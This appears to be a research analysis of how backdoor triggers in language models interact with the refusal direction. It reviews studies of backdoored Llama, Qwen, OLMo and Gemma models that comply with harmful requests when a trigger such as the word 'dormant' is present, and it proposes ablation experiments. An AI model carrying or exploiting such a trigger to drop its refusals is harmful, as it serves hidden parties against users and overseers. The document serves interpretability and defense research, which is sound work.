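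Hughes and colleagues interpret the drop in sensitivity as a sign that the trigger routes computation around the refusal mechanism. But if the model computed its refusal signal as usual and a separate signal overrode it, the refusal signal's sensitivity shouldn't change much. A large drop suggests that the trigger interferes with how the model computes the refusal signal. This doesn't show that the trigger suppresses the signal, which can become less sensitive without becoming smaller. For instance, a very large trigger signal could reduce the influence of everything else when the model rescales its activations. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the backdoor and the refusal direction are unrelated.

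### Weaker refusal without the trigger

Backdoor training may also weaken refusal in general, leaving less of it for the trigger to suppress. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers with its most effective refusal backdoor, and which models Hughes and colleagues name as having a slightly shorter refusal vector.

| Model | Harmful answers with trigger (%) | Harmful answers without trigger (%) | Named as having a shorter refusal vector |
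|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 38 | 11 | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 22 | 13 | Yes |
| OLMo-3 7B | 64 | 1 | No |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 82 | 23 | Yes |
| Gemma-3 12B | 79 | 45 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 40 | 0 | No |

The three models with the shorter vectors are also the three that comply most often without the trigger. With only six models, this could be a coincidence, and the compliance rates and vector lengths may come from different backdoored versions of the models. But we'd expect this pattern if training had slightly weakened the refusal signal on all harmful requests.

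Scores on TruthfulQA, the test about misconceptions, are further evidence that the refusal backdoors use the refusal direction. These backdoors lowered accuracy compared with clean fine-tuning, as ablating the refusal direction did in the 2024 study, while the backdoors that made the model's tone negative raised it. However, Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safety training also lowered TruthfulQA accuracy. Accuracy may therefore drop whenever a model stops refusing, whatever the mechanism.

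Hughes and colleagues also trained backdoors with a penalty for changing the model's activations or outputs on prompts without the trigger. The refusal backdoors' average success rate fell to about 9%, compared with about 39% for similar models trained without the penalty, even though the penalty should not hinder a backdoor that acts only when the trigger is present. Training badly damaged two of the eight penalized models, both versions of Llama-3.1 8B, but they account for only a small part of the difference. Backdoors that made the tone negative worked much better under the penalty, with an average success rate of about 68% when the damaged models are left out.

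The penalty seems to block a change that refusal backdoors normally rely on, and that change must affect ordinary prompts too. The change could be a weaker refusal signal or a higher threshold for refusing. Either way, the trigger would only need to lower the projection a little to make the model comply. A small drop in the projection on triggered prompts would then be harder to interpret than the simple example suggests.

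### Projections with the trigger present

The most direct evidence would be the projection of triggered prompts onto the refusal direction. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this measurement for a backdoored Llama-2 7B. The trigger is the word "dormant" in the model's own previous answer. With the trigger present, the model complies with 94% to 99% of harmful requests, depending on the share of poisoned training examples.

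One test compared 100 pairs of conversations, using a refusal direction computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Both conversations in a pair ended with the same harmful request, and their earlier answers differed by one word, such as "serene" in place of "dormant". The projection onto the refusal direction was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs, and the average fell from 71.04 to 67.89.

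Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trigger suppresses the refusal signal. The direction of the effect is very consistent, but the signal falls by only 3.15, or about 4%. As support, they cite a large standardized effect size of 1.18, which is the average fall divided by its standard deviation across pairs. This effect size shows that the fall varied little between pairs, not that it was large enough to stop refusal.

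How much the trigger's effect on the projection matters depends on the average projection of harmless requests, which the paper doesn't report. If that average were 66, the trigger would remove about 60% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests. If it were 20, the trigger would remove about 6%, and something else would probably have to explain why the model complies. In the adversarial-suffix experiment, by contrast, Arditi and colleagues measured harmless instructions, so they could show that the signal along the refusal direction fell to about the harmless level.

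Zhang and colleagues also measured only the final layer. Activations there mostly reflect the next word, so a lower projection onto the refusal direction could result from the switch to compliance instead of causing it. The 2024 search excluded the last fifth of the layers for a similar reason. Measuring the middle layers, where the refusal direction is usually most effective, would be more informative.

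They also didn't measure how the word "dormant" affects a model without the backdoor, or how other rare words affect the backdoored one, so some of the small fall in the projection might come from the word itself. They didn't generate answers for the 100 pairs either, so they couldn't compare conversations where the backdoor worked with any where it failed. The result fits weak suppression, but it also fits a bypass that lowers the projection as a side effect, and they didn't use ablation or addition to distinguish the two.

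Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, compared whole activations in backdoored versions of Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the first layer, activations on harmful prompts with the trigger resembled those on harmful prompts without it, but in later layers they came to resemble those on harmless prompts. Suppression would explain this, but bypass could too, since a model that is about to answer a request may have similar activations whatever led it to answer. The paper's averages also combine prompts on which the backdoor worked with prompts on which it didn't, because triggers at the start of a prompt produced harmful answers in only 38% to 70% of cases.

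Hughes and colleagues released their models, so a better experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could measure the projection in every layer for harmful requests with the trigger, without it, and with a random token in its place, using harmless requests as the baseline. They could then reset the projection on triggered requests to test whether any fall causes the model to comply. The clearest answer would come from models in which the trigger works well and refusal is otherwise intact, such as OLMo-3 7B.

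### Backdoors that cause refusal

The same question applies to the opposite kind of backdoor, where the trigger makes a model refuse harmless requests. The trigger could increase the activations' projection onto the refusal direction, or it could produce a refusal through another mechanism.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe refusal backdoors as harder to suppress than their other backdoors. They suggest that refusal backdoors reuse the model's ordinary safety mechanisms, which would make it difficult to remove the backdoors without harming those mechanisms. But subtracting one of their shared features did stop all the triggered refusals.

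Language-switching backdoors are partly comparable. The overlap reported in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* means that only three to six of the ten most important trigger heads are also among the ten most important language heads. A refusal backdoor might likewise depend only partly on the refusal direction.

The year-triggered backdoor that Yu and colleagues planted would allow a simple test, because its payload is a fixed refusal. Researchers could take the refusal direction from the original chat model, ablate it in the backdoored model, and then give that model harmful requests without the trigger and harmless requests with it. If the model stopped refusing the harmful requests but still gave the fixed refusal to the harmless ones, the backdoor would not depend on that direction to refuse.
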